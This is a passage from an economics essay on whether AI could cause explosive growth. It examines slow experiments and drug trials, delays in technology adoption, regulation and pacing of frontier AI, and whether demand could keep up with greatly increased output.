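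Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) builds a similar limit into a model of research. Its main example uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between research tasks, and machines, including laboratory equipment, initially account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, it would be 1.44 times as fast.

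Automating human tasks makes a much bigger difference. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of researchers' tasks speeds up progress fourfold, and automating 90% speeds it up 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires automating about half of them.

These limits are too high for research that has to wait for natural processes. In the model, a laboratory that gets some tasks done for free can spend the savings on the others. That money can hire more technicians, but it can't shorten a five-year patient follow-up. If the savings can't speed up the remaining tasks, the limit of 2.25 falls to 1.5, the same as Amdahl's law gives when a third of the time is eliminated.

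The value of σ comes partly from a study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and thinks the gains in drug development and particle physics may be modest.

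### Drug trials, phase by phase

Drug development is the best-documented case of slow research. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an American industry group, gives these averages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*:

| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Find a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
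| Phase II | Look for benefits, usually in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm benefits and harms, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Regulator decides | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

For each drug that reaches the market, about twelve others fail. If AI chose drugs well enough to double the success rate in phase II, twice as many would win approval, even if every trial took as long as before.

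The times in the table include much more than biology. Companies have to find hospitals, enrol patients, clean up data, write reports and raise money for the next phase.

| Part of the process | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | AI that searches medical records, more hospitals | Rare diseases have few patients |
| Waiting for enough patients to fall ill or recover | Larger trials | The time the drug takes to work |
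| Long-term follow-up | Surrogate endpoints | Harms that appear late |
| Reports and gaps between phases | AI paperwork, overlapping phases | Very little |
| Review | Faster analysis, review that starts before the trial ends | Judgements about acceptable risk |

Larger trials help when the delay comes from waiting for events to happen. If a heart drug trial needs to record 300 heart attacks, and 2% of its patients have one each year, it takes a year and a half with 10,000 patients and six months with 30,000. But if the drug needs two years to clear an artery, extra patients won't make it work sooner.

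A surrogate endpoint is an early sign that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. In HIV trials, researchers can measure the amount of virus in the blood within months instead of waiting for people to develop AIDS. But surrogates can mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased deaths. AI might find better surrogates, but researchers would still need long trials to check that they predicted the real outcome.

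Better drugs would also make trials shorter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a trial needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each of two groups, where d is the benefit measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with a d of 0.1 needs 1,600 people per group, while one five times as effective needs 64. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. He points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

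Simulation could replace some tests, as it already does in engineering, where the physics is well understood. Nobody can yet simulate a whole patient, because much of human biology is unknown. Materials researchers can also shorten aging tests by heating their samples. By a common rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so a plastic kept at 30°C above normal ages a year in six or seven weeks. This works only if heat speeds up the same reactions that age the plastic at normal temperatures.

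### The Covid-19 vaccines as a test

The American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. US regulators authorised it on 18 December.

| Stage | Moderna's vaccine | Average drug |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase I to start of phase III | 4.4 months | 5.9 years |
| Start of phase III to application | 4.1 months | 3.3 years |
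| Review | 18 days | 1.3 years |
| Total | 9 months | 10.5 years |

The vaccine was developed about fourteen times as fast as the average, so most of the usual ten years can't be biologically necessary for every product. The speed came from overlapping phases, government money that paid for factories before anyone knew the results, and regulators who gave the vaccine priority, with little help from AI.

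The vaccine was also an unusually favourable case. Researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and messenger RNA. The vaccine prevented about 94% of cases, and the disease was spreading so fast that 196 of the trial's 30,000 participants fell ill within months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or much more time. The December decision was an emergency authorisation, which required less follow-up than full approval.

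About three of phase III's four months were spent waiting. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and regulators wanted half of them to have at least two months of safety follow-up afterwards. Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months, but that would have meant accepting less safety data. Faster design would hardly have helped, since design had taken only days.

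### When does waiting limit growth?

As with mines, a long wait doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. If each drug takes ten years to test and AI lets companies start testing 1,000 a year instead of 100, they will still finish only 100 a year for the first ten years. After that, they will finish 1,000 a year, provided there are enough patients for all the trials.

Waiting limits growth permanently only when each round of invention needs the results of the last. If a round takes D years and improves technology by a factor of m, technology grows by m^(1/D) − 1 a year. For technology alone to grow at 30% a year, each round would have to achieve the following:

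| Length of one round | Improvement needed per round |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 3 years | 2.2-fold |
| 10 years | 13.8-fold |

Clinical trials are a poor guide to the whole economy because the fast-growth models depend mainly on better robots, chips, software and power equipment. A redesigned chip spends roughly three months in the factory, and a robot maker can test a new gripper within weeks. Software experiments, which drive automated AI research, can take hours. Slow medical research wouldn't stop robot factories from multiplying, although Jones warns that slow fields could still hold back average growth if people can't easily replace what those fields produce.

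In Asterisk's 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the Epoch AI review, one of the main disagreements was whether parallel experiments can replace sequential ones. Clancy argued that researchers have to test their ideas against reality, which means waiting for diseases to progress or for rockets to be built and blown up. Besiroglu replied that a rich enough economy could afford to launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, even though it would waste a lot of rockets.

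Simple statistics suggest that testing more designs in parallel helps only up to a point. Suppose the quality of new designs follows a bell curve centred on the best existing one. The best of 100 designs will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the starting point. If engineers instead test ten designs, start again from the best, and do this ten times in all, they gain about 15 standard deviations from the same 100 designs. No feasible number of designs tested in a single round could match that. The example favours testing in rounds, because it assumes that improvement never gets harder, but it shows why learning between rounds is so valuable.

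Besiroglu also expected AI to design more informative experiments and to make some experiments unnecessary, for instance by predicting which drugs are toxic. Clancy considered all of this speculative. He didn't think slow experiments alone would prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up with many other small bottlenecks. For example, robots might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice because the training data accumulate only that fast.

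Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%. By the end of their discussion, Besiroglu said the evidence could reasonably support any probability from 25% to 75%.

### Could biology advance a century in ten years?

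The best-known forecast of faster research is in an essay by Amodei, who guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years. By "powerful AI" he means millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners and can direct laboratory work. The 5–10 years begin only once these systems exist.

Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up seems possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of research time. Amodei answers that many, perhaps most, important discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Running more projects at once increases total progress, but each project still needs a minimum time. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

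He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that together these drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

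CRISPR shows that good ideas can go unused for decades, but such cases are easier to remember than ideas that researchers couldn't pursue until they had a better microscope. Amodei's emphasis on tools also weakens his case for parallel research, because researchers can't start work that depends on a tool until the tool exists.

The forecast is more plausible for laboratory discoveries than for approved treatments. At today's average pace, a drug that entered trials on the first day would still be in review ten years later. Amodei assumes that trials of very effective drugs could take about a year, which would leave time for several attempts. Moderna's nine months show that this is possible in a favourable case, but drugs against ageing are a harder case. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing it.

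### Can AI get by with fewer experiments?

In 2023, Clancy asked whether AI could find ways to design much more efficient experiments. Some evidence now suggests that it can, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, one at a time, on a single chip.

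The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months.

This kind of gain reduces the waiting itself. A 2.3-fold gain would cut the six years of waiting in the earlier example to 2.6 years if they consisted of many short experiments, but it would save no time if they consisted of one six-year follow-up.

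The tasks were also much easier to learn from than most science, since scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' solutions did either, so this may reflect the tasks more than a weakness of AI.

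Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The best models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess that repeats the last score and the best accuracy that random noise allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030. Researchers could then skip many experiments of this kind, though predicting a language model's test score is very different from predicting how a patient will respond to a drug.

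TasteVal doesn't measure skill at choosing what to study. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of human research but resembled its concrete approaches much less. A proposal can differ from what people did and still be good, so this is only weak evidence of poor judgement.

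In biology, AI has most clearly shortened the design stage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic's models spent a 48-hour session designing small proteins that latch onto chosen targets. Such work used to take engineers months per target. If the design work took six months and led to an average drug, doing it in two days would shorten the drug's path to approval by less than 5%.

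A discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 shows the same imbalance. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database. The agents found an unfamiliar family of enzymes next to repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. The company's scientists gave only high-level direction, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026).

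The finding's originality is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) cites a University of Copenhagen expert who said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work.

The enzymes' function was still unknown when Anthropic last updated its post, five weeks after publishing it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report one clue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*: the repeated DNA is highly active when a virus carrying it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. To find out what the enzymes do, biologists will have to grow bacteria, infect them and see what changes, and each result will help them decide which experiment to run next.

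## Do slow adoption and regulation delay growth or cap it?

People have often taken decades to put a working invention to use. If AI keeps improving, such a lag only delays growth, because an economy that always runs ten years behind the best technology grows as fast as one that keeps up. But if AI brings a single large gain, slow adoption spreads it over more years and lowers the peak growth rate. Regulation can also delay growth, or cap it by permanently reserving essential work for people.

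### Why electric factories took decades

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which hadn't yet raised productivity much, with early electric power. According to figures of his repeated in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1900, two decades after the light bulb was patented, and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of power in US manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. An S-shaped curve through these manufacturing figures takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

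Before electrification, factories ran on steam or water power, which reached the machines through heavy shafts and belts. At first, owners often added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order the work required, in a lighter, single-storey building, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But this usually meant building a new factory, which didn't pay while the old one was still serviceable. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17, when large central power stations took over from factories' own generators. Political changes helped by largely freeing the utilities from regulation by town governments.

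For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, with faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The gains from electricity were therefore only delayed. David and Wright attribute part of the acceleration to the end of mass immigration, which made labour scarce and led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. But TFP in the whole private economy rose by only about 2% a year in that decade, so the end of a long delay needn't bring anything like explosive growth.

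### Lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach up to 166 countries after their invention. The average was 47 years and the median 35. The 2010 published version gives an average of 45 years, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies, gives 41.

Newer technologies have spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented a decade later has an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. That trend has lasted two centuries, though Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue forever.

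These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, not how widely people there eventually use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates the two separately for 25 technologies. Late arrival moves a country's adoption curve to the right, while barriers to using the technology lower it. According to *How do new technologies diffuse*, developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. If AI arrived in every hospital but doctors used it for only half of what it could do, part of the gain would be missing even though the delay was over.

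### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. They divide the process into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes what limits the speed of each stage. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, because the job involves more than answering exam questions. Some products have to learn from real use, which is one reason self-driving cars took so long. Firms also have to reorganise, as factories did to use electricity.

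In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the barriers lie outside the technology. Doctors, for example, are subject to malpractice law and professional codes. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. But only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

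A better AI might still overcome some of these barriers. If it made fewer mistakes than doctors and its maker accepted liability, hospitals would have much less reason to hesitate to use it. Better AI would have no effect on other barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

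### How slow adoption lowers the peak

Suppose AI will eventually make output ten times as large, and each additional percentage point of adoption raises output by the same percentage. If adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve, growth is fastest when adoption reaches 50%. At that moment,

peak growth = 1.1 × ln(G) ÷ T

where G is the total gain and T is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. The 1.1 is half of ln 9 and comes from the shape of the curve. The formula gives a logarithmic rate, which the table converts into ordinary percentages:

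| Total gain | 5 years from 10% to 90% | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Tenfold | 66% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Hundredfold | 175% | 66% | 29% | 18% |

If a tenfold gain in output spreads in ten years, annual growth peaks at 29%. Another 3% of growth from other sources raises the peak to 33% and keeps growth above the 30% threshold for two to three years. If the gain spreads as slowly as electric power did in American factories, growth peaks at only 9%. Slow adoption therefore caps the growth rate, but output still ends up ten times as large.

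The result depends only a little on how AI spreads. If it spreads from firm to firm and each adopting firm produces ten times as much, the ten-year peak is 26%, reached when about a quarter of firms have adopted it. If it spreads from task to task, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and machines doing ten times as much of each automated task, the peak is also 26%. But it comes much later, when machines do about three-quarters of tasks, because the remaining human tasks hold output back until then.

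Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that technology adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use each technology. If many people used AI only lightly, that would lower peak growth further.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a long enough delay could prevent explosive growth. They give the example of a 10,000-fold gain spread evenly over 80 years, which is 12% a year. They doubt that automation would take so long, and consider 30–40 years the slowest plausible transition, over which the same gain would average 26–36% a year. But this answer depends on the size of the gain as much as on the delay, since a tenfold gain over 30 years would average only 8% a year.

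### When the technology keeps improving

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a country's technology is the world's best technology of D years ago. If the best technology improves at a rate g, then

growth of technology in use = g × (1 − yearly change in D)

If the lag is constant, the country's technology still grows at the full rate g, but its people are poorer than they would be without the lag. At the postwar US rate of technology growth, each additional year of lag lowers a country's income per person by about 2%. If output were growing at 30% a year, a constant five-year lag would keep it 73% below what the newest technology allows, without slowing its growth.

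Slow adoption and regulation cap growth, rather than just delaying it, when the lag between inventing a technology and using it keeps getting longer. If the lag lengthens by half a year every year, annual growth of 30% falls to 14%. If it lengthens by a full year every year, as it does when nobody replaces an old air traffic control system, growth from new technology stops.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. A firm that replaces its systems every ten years, each time with the newest version, works on average with technology that is five years old, however fast the technology improves. But this assumes that firms can skip the versions in between. If each new way of working builds on the last and takes years to learn, firms can't skip any and will fall further behind.

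Two views of technological history differ on the same point. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), expects AI to spread in a series of S-curves that speed up growth for a while before it settles at a somewhat higher rate than before. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that US productivity has tended to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with only one break in 130 years, around 1930, after electrification. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also thinks individual technologies follow S-curves. But *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his theory as one in which new technologies keep succeeding old ones, each with a steeper curve than the last.

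If a new technology that raised output tenfold arrived every ten years, long-run growth would average 26% a year whether each one took ten years to spread or thirty. Slow adoption would only delay the acceleration. So Hammond's conclusion holds only if major inventions stop or become less frequent, but the evidence from electrification is about how fast they spread.

### Could AI do its own integration?

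Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI could do some of the work of its own adoption. It could rewrite a company's old software, clean up its records, train its staff and plan the new workflow. People already do some of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI engineers who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI to their needs. If AI could do these engineers' work, every customer could have a team of AI systems doing it.

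Some barriers to adoption are also easier to remove than they look. Almost a year after the first "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to reorganise anything. But OpenAI was changing software it controlled, which is the easiest kind of change to make.

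New firms run mostly by AI could also avoid reorganising, since they would have no old factories or staff. Suppose such firms start with 1% of the economy's resources, produce ten times as much with them as older firms would, and double in size each year relative to those firms. They would have half the resources in under seven years, and the economy's annual growth would peak at 43%. If they grew only 20% a year relative to older firms, the peak would be 10%. For the peak to exceed 30%, they would have to grow about 66% a year relative to older firms.

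Bypassing incumbents is possible for a software company, but harder for a hospital chain or an electricity supplier. A new airline needs aircraft, airport slots, an operating licence and passengers who trust it. The approach therefore works best where customers can switch easily and the law doesn't protect existing firms. In the rest of the economy, AI might shorten integration from years to months, but firms might still have to wait for approval, just as a drug designed more quickly still has to be approved by a regulator.

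### Adoption in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and puts adoption by organisations at 88%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that firms expect only modest further adoption over the next three years, with a net 4% expecting to go from using no AI to using some.

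These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan cites an earlier finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI, and an estimate that they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Korinek and colleagues likewise start their scenarios for 2030 by assuming that AI took part in about 1.4% of US work in mid-2026. If that share followed the ten-year curve in the table, it would reach half of all work in about 2036. If it followed the thirty-year curve of electrification, it would reach half in the mid-2050s.

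The 2026 figures show that access is no longer much of a barrier, but it is too early to tell from them which curve AI is on. Firms can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, but the slow part of adoption may come afterward, as it did with electrification, where it came after firms had installed their first motor.

### Can governments hold AI back?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three kinds of regulation. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, ban AI from certain work such as court cases or unsupervised medical care, or use intellectual property law to limit training data. They argue that such rules would have to cover most of the world and last for decades to keep growth near its historical rate. But the prospect of multiplying output many times over would give every government a strong reason to abandon them.

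Limits on computing power would also weaken with time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved every 9 to 16 months as software improved. If AI training improved at that pace, after ten years a developer could get the same result with between 1/180 and 1/10,000 of the computing. A limit would therefore delay a system by some years but not stop it permanently, unless the government kept lowering the limit and monitoring ever smaller computers.

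They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Countries could restrict nuclear power without giving up much because coal and gas also produce electricity. Giving up nuclear weapons meant accepting a military disadvantage, and agreements have not stopped their spread. Arms control has partly worked, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years. But those nine include the United States and China, the two largest economies, and AI adoption in those two alone would be enough to change world growth.

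Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is Britain's attempt to control the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and Britain repealed them. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners. It is weak evidence about whether governments can restrain a technology's use at home, because Britain was using the machines as fast as it could.

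Erdil and Besiroglu judge both regulation and scarce resources unlikely to block explosive growth. But they think large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into acting, and they note that the size of today's computing facilities makes training easier to regulate.

### Resistance from people who would lose

In his review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* (2021), Benjamin Jones considers 30% annual growth very unlikely, partly because it would make so much existing equipment and skill worthless. The move from horses to aircraft replaced stables and coach drivers with airports and pilots. If productivity doubled every two and a half years, the next such change would come within a few years, and airlines and pilots would try to stop it. Governments already struggle with protests by displaced workers at ordinary growth rates.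 They also employ many people themselves, often in powerful unions, and seem unlikely to replace them quickly.

Davidson replies that much of AI's early work would be in services, such as teaching and legal advice, that need little new infrastructure. Where the law requires a qualified person, AI could do most of the work and that person could approve it. He agrees that politics could delay growth significantly, but argues that the delay would not be permanent, because if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

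How long a fast-growing region takes to produce half of world output depends on its initial share. A region that starts with 1% and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%, takes about 20 years. One that starts with 10% takes just over nine. At that point world growth is 16.5% and still rising, so resistance elsewhere has delayed the acceleration. A small region might not get that far, though, because it would need to import chips, copper and machinery from countries that could refuse to sell them.

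Jones also points out that most people already live in countries that fail to use existing technology, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the leading economies, and in some cases 100 times lower. Rivalry with richer countries hasn't forced their governments to fix weak property rights or corruption. This is good evidence against Davidson's expectation that other countries would follow the permissive region, but weaker evidence against his alternative, in which that region outgrows them.

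Hammond makes a broader claim about institutions, comparing growth of 30% to a car that accelerates from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which would kill a passenger who can easily survive going from 0 to 60. He argues that China's growth of 10–15% isn't a reassuring precedent, because China started from a much lower base. In his view, anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is implicitly forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

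The claim is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much growth institutions can bear. Courts and planning offices could also use AI to work faster, if governments let them. Even if current institutions can't coexist with explosive growth, governments might change the institutions rather than give up the growth. A government that feared falling behind a rival might suspend property rights, for example, as governments have done in wartime.

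### Licences, bans and pacing

A licensing requirement that AI can eventually meet delays growth rather than capping it. If a regulator takes three years to approve each new medical AI, hospitals use systems that are three years old, but their technology improves as fast as everyone else's. The approval process caps growth only if applications arrive faster than the regulator can process them, because the wait then lengthens every year. The same is true of building permits.

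A permanent ban on AI in some professions can cap output, because the reserved work becomes a weak link. Suppose the law reserves a fifth of all tasks for people and σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Even with infinitely productive machines everywhere else, output can rise at most tenfold if everyone whose work AI takes over can move into the reserved professions, and can only double if nobody can. The lower figure is more relevant under licensing, because rules that keep out machines usually keep out untrained people too. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that lower limit in about two and a half years.

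The ceiling depends heavily on what the ban requires. If the professional only had to check and sign the AI's work, and this took a tenth of the time, the law would in effect reserve 2% of tasks instead of 20%. The ceiling would then be about fivefold if nobody could move and more than 260-fold if everyone could. Benjamin Jones is right that even a small remaining human task is a bottleneck, but requiring a signature would leave a much higher ceiling than requiring a consultation.

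Proposals made in 2026 to pace frontier AI would apply to the development of new models rather than their use. A single pause would delay growth without lowering its later rate. A compulsory wait before each new generation would also lower the growth rate, provided that growth was limited by how quickly models improved. For example, if a new generation arrived every six months and each raised output by 14%, the economy would grow by 30% a year. Adding three months between generations would reduce that to 19%.

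If AI took over its own research, each generation of models might take weeks to develop instead of months, and the compulsory wait would then limit how quickly new generations arrived. With a three-month wait and the same gain per generation, growth could still reach 69% a year. Keeping growth below 30% would require a wait of about six months in every country able to build such models.

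## Would there be enough demand for so much output?

Even if governments let AI do all the work, firms would soon stop producing things that nobody buys. People might already have enough, lack the time to enjoy more, prefer the work of other people, or lose the wages they now spend. Some of these objections are much stronger than others. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas list five conditions that must all hold for such growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Two concern demand: people have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines make, and somebody has to have the income to buy it.

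### Could people run out of things to want?

In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel observed that richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food. If food spending rises by 0.3% for each 1% of extra income, a family that becomes ten times richer spends only about twice as much on food, and food's share of its budget falls from, say, 10% to 2%. Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that about 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% are today, although people eat more.

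Engel's law can't hold for every good at once. If a family spends all its extra income, its spending has to rise by an average of 1% for each 1% rise in income, so when food takes a smaller share, something else takes a larger one. People could be satiated in general only if they left the extra money unspent.

Even lighting, a common example of satiation, is not a clear case. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, says that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and that people obviously didn't use 40,000 times as much. A commenter replied that they used about 13,000 times as much. If so, spending on light fell by only two-thirds. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, considers demand for computing, where for decades use has grown about as fast as prices have fallen, keeping the industry's share of the economy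 roughly constant.

Economists can also describe satiation with a bounded utility function, in which well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption c rises:

well-being = B − 1 ÷ c

If c is 1 today, doubling it brings half of all the improvement that any increase could bring. A tenfold increase brings 90% and a hundredfold increase 99%. A person with these tastes always prefers more to less, but has little reason to wait for it. In standard models, people save until

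growth of consumption = (r − ρ) ÷ η

where r is the return on investment, ρ is impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the example above, η is 2. If investments return 50% a year and ρ is 1%, consumption grows by 49% a year when η is 1, by 24.5% when it is 2 and by 16% when it is 3. These are logarithmic rates, and on that scale explosive growth begins at 26%. So bounded utility could keep growth below the threshold, but it would do so by making people spend more now, which is the opposite of a shortage of customers.

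The usual reply to the satiation objection is that people keep finding new things to want. Imas mentions air conditioning, international travel and video games, and suggests that AI could add life extension. Rich households' spending also shows that most people's existing wants are far from met. In 2022, the top fifth of US households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth. But at 30% annual growth, average spending would increase 4.3-fold in less than six years. Evidence that people would want even more than that has to come from the very rich, and part of what they buy is status, which can't be mass-produced.

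In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that economists study how much AI will raise productivity but rarely ask what the extra productivity would be for. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a solved problem stops contributing to it. A monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have predicted that printing would become the main source of growth. Within 50 years presses were printing millions of books a year, but printing is now only 0.5% of UK GDP, and electricity generation is about 2%.

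Coyle is right that cheap things become a small part of the economy. That alone doesn't make growth slow, because people spend what they save on books and light on other things, and output rises quickly if machines can supply those too. Her argument is stronger if AI can't solve the remaining problems quickly. People would pay a great deal for a cure for dementia, for example, but the clinical trials would take years, so growth would be limited by supply despite strong demand.

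### Are there enough hours in the day?

Consumption takes time, and even a billionaire has only 24 hours a day. The economist Gary Becker built this into a model in 1965. In his account, households combine goods with their own hours to produce what they actually want, such as a meal or an evening at the cinema. Each activity therefore has a full price:

full price = cost of the goods + hours needed × value of an hour

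If someone values an hour of her time at $20, a two-hour film with a $15 ticket costs her $55, including her time. If she becomes ten times richer and values her time ten times as highly, the same film costs her $415, nearly all of it time. She will want to get more out of each hour, perhaps by paying for a better seat or a driver.

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder drew a gloomier conclusion in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970). He expected that people who had more goods but no more time would start consuming several things at once, like a man who tries to enjoy coffee, a cigar, cognac, a newspaper and Bach in the same hour after dinner. Eventually, more goods would add little, because nobody would have time to use them.

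A simple time budget shows when this might matter. Suppose someone sleeps for eight hours a day, works for five (averaged over the week), and spends three on chores and travel. That leaves eight hours for consumption. She spends $80 a day, or $10 per free hour. Machines then take over her job and her chores, which doubles her free time to 16 hours, and her spending grows by 30% a year:

| Years of 30% growth | Spending per day | Spending per free hour |
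|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $10 |
| 10 | $1,100 | $69 |
| 20 | $15,200 | $950 |
| 30 | $210,000 | $13,100 |

Doubling the free time of the woman in the example would use up less than three years of growth. After that, she has to spend more per hour. Fortune (2026) reports that 159 million people went to shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025 and that its revenue passed $25 billion. That is about $160 per person, or roughly $50 an hour for a three-hour show. After ten years, she would be spending more than that every waking hour. After thirty, she could charter a large private jet 24 hours a day.

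Some spending doesn't take up the buyer's time. People would benefit from a safer house, a cleaner river or a thousand AI researchers working on their heart condition even while they slept, and better medicine would give them more hours. Past growth also suggests that people can absorb large increases in spending. Income per person in the leading economies has risen about twentyfold in 150 years, so even if free time doubled, spending per free hour rose tenfold. At 30% growth a year, another twentyfold rise would take about eleven years. Limited time is therefore a weak objection to a first decade of explosive growth, but it becomes a more serious one by the third decade.

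### What if people want things made by people?

Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but people still watch human champions. Some people might likewise want a human therapist, teacher or priest, however good the machine is. Erdil and Besiroglu model this preference the same way as tasks that machines can't do. Here f is the fraction of consumption that has to come from humans.

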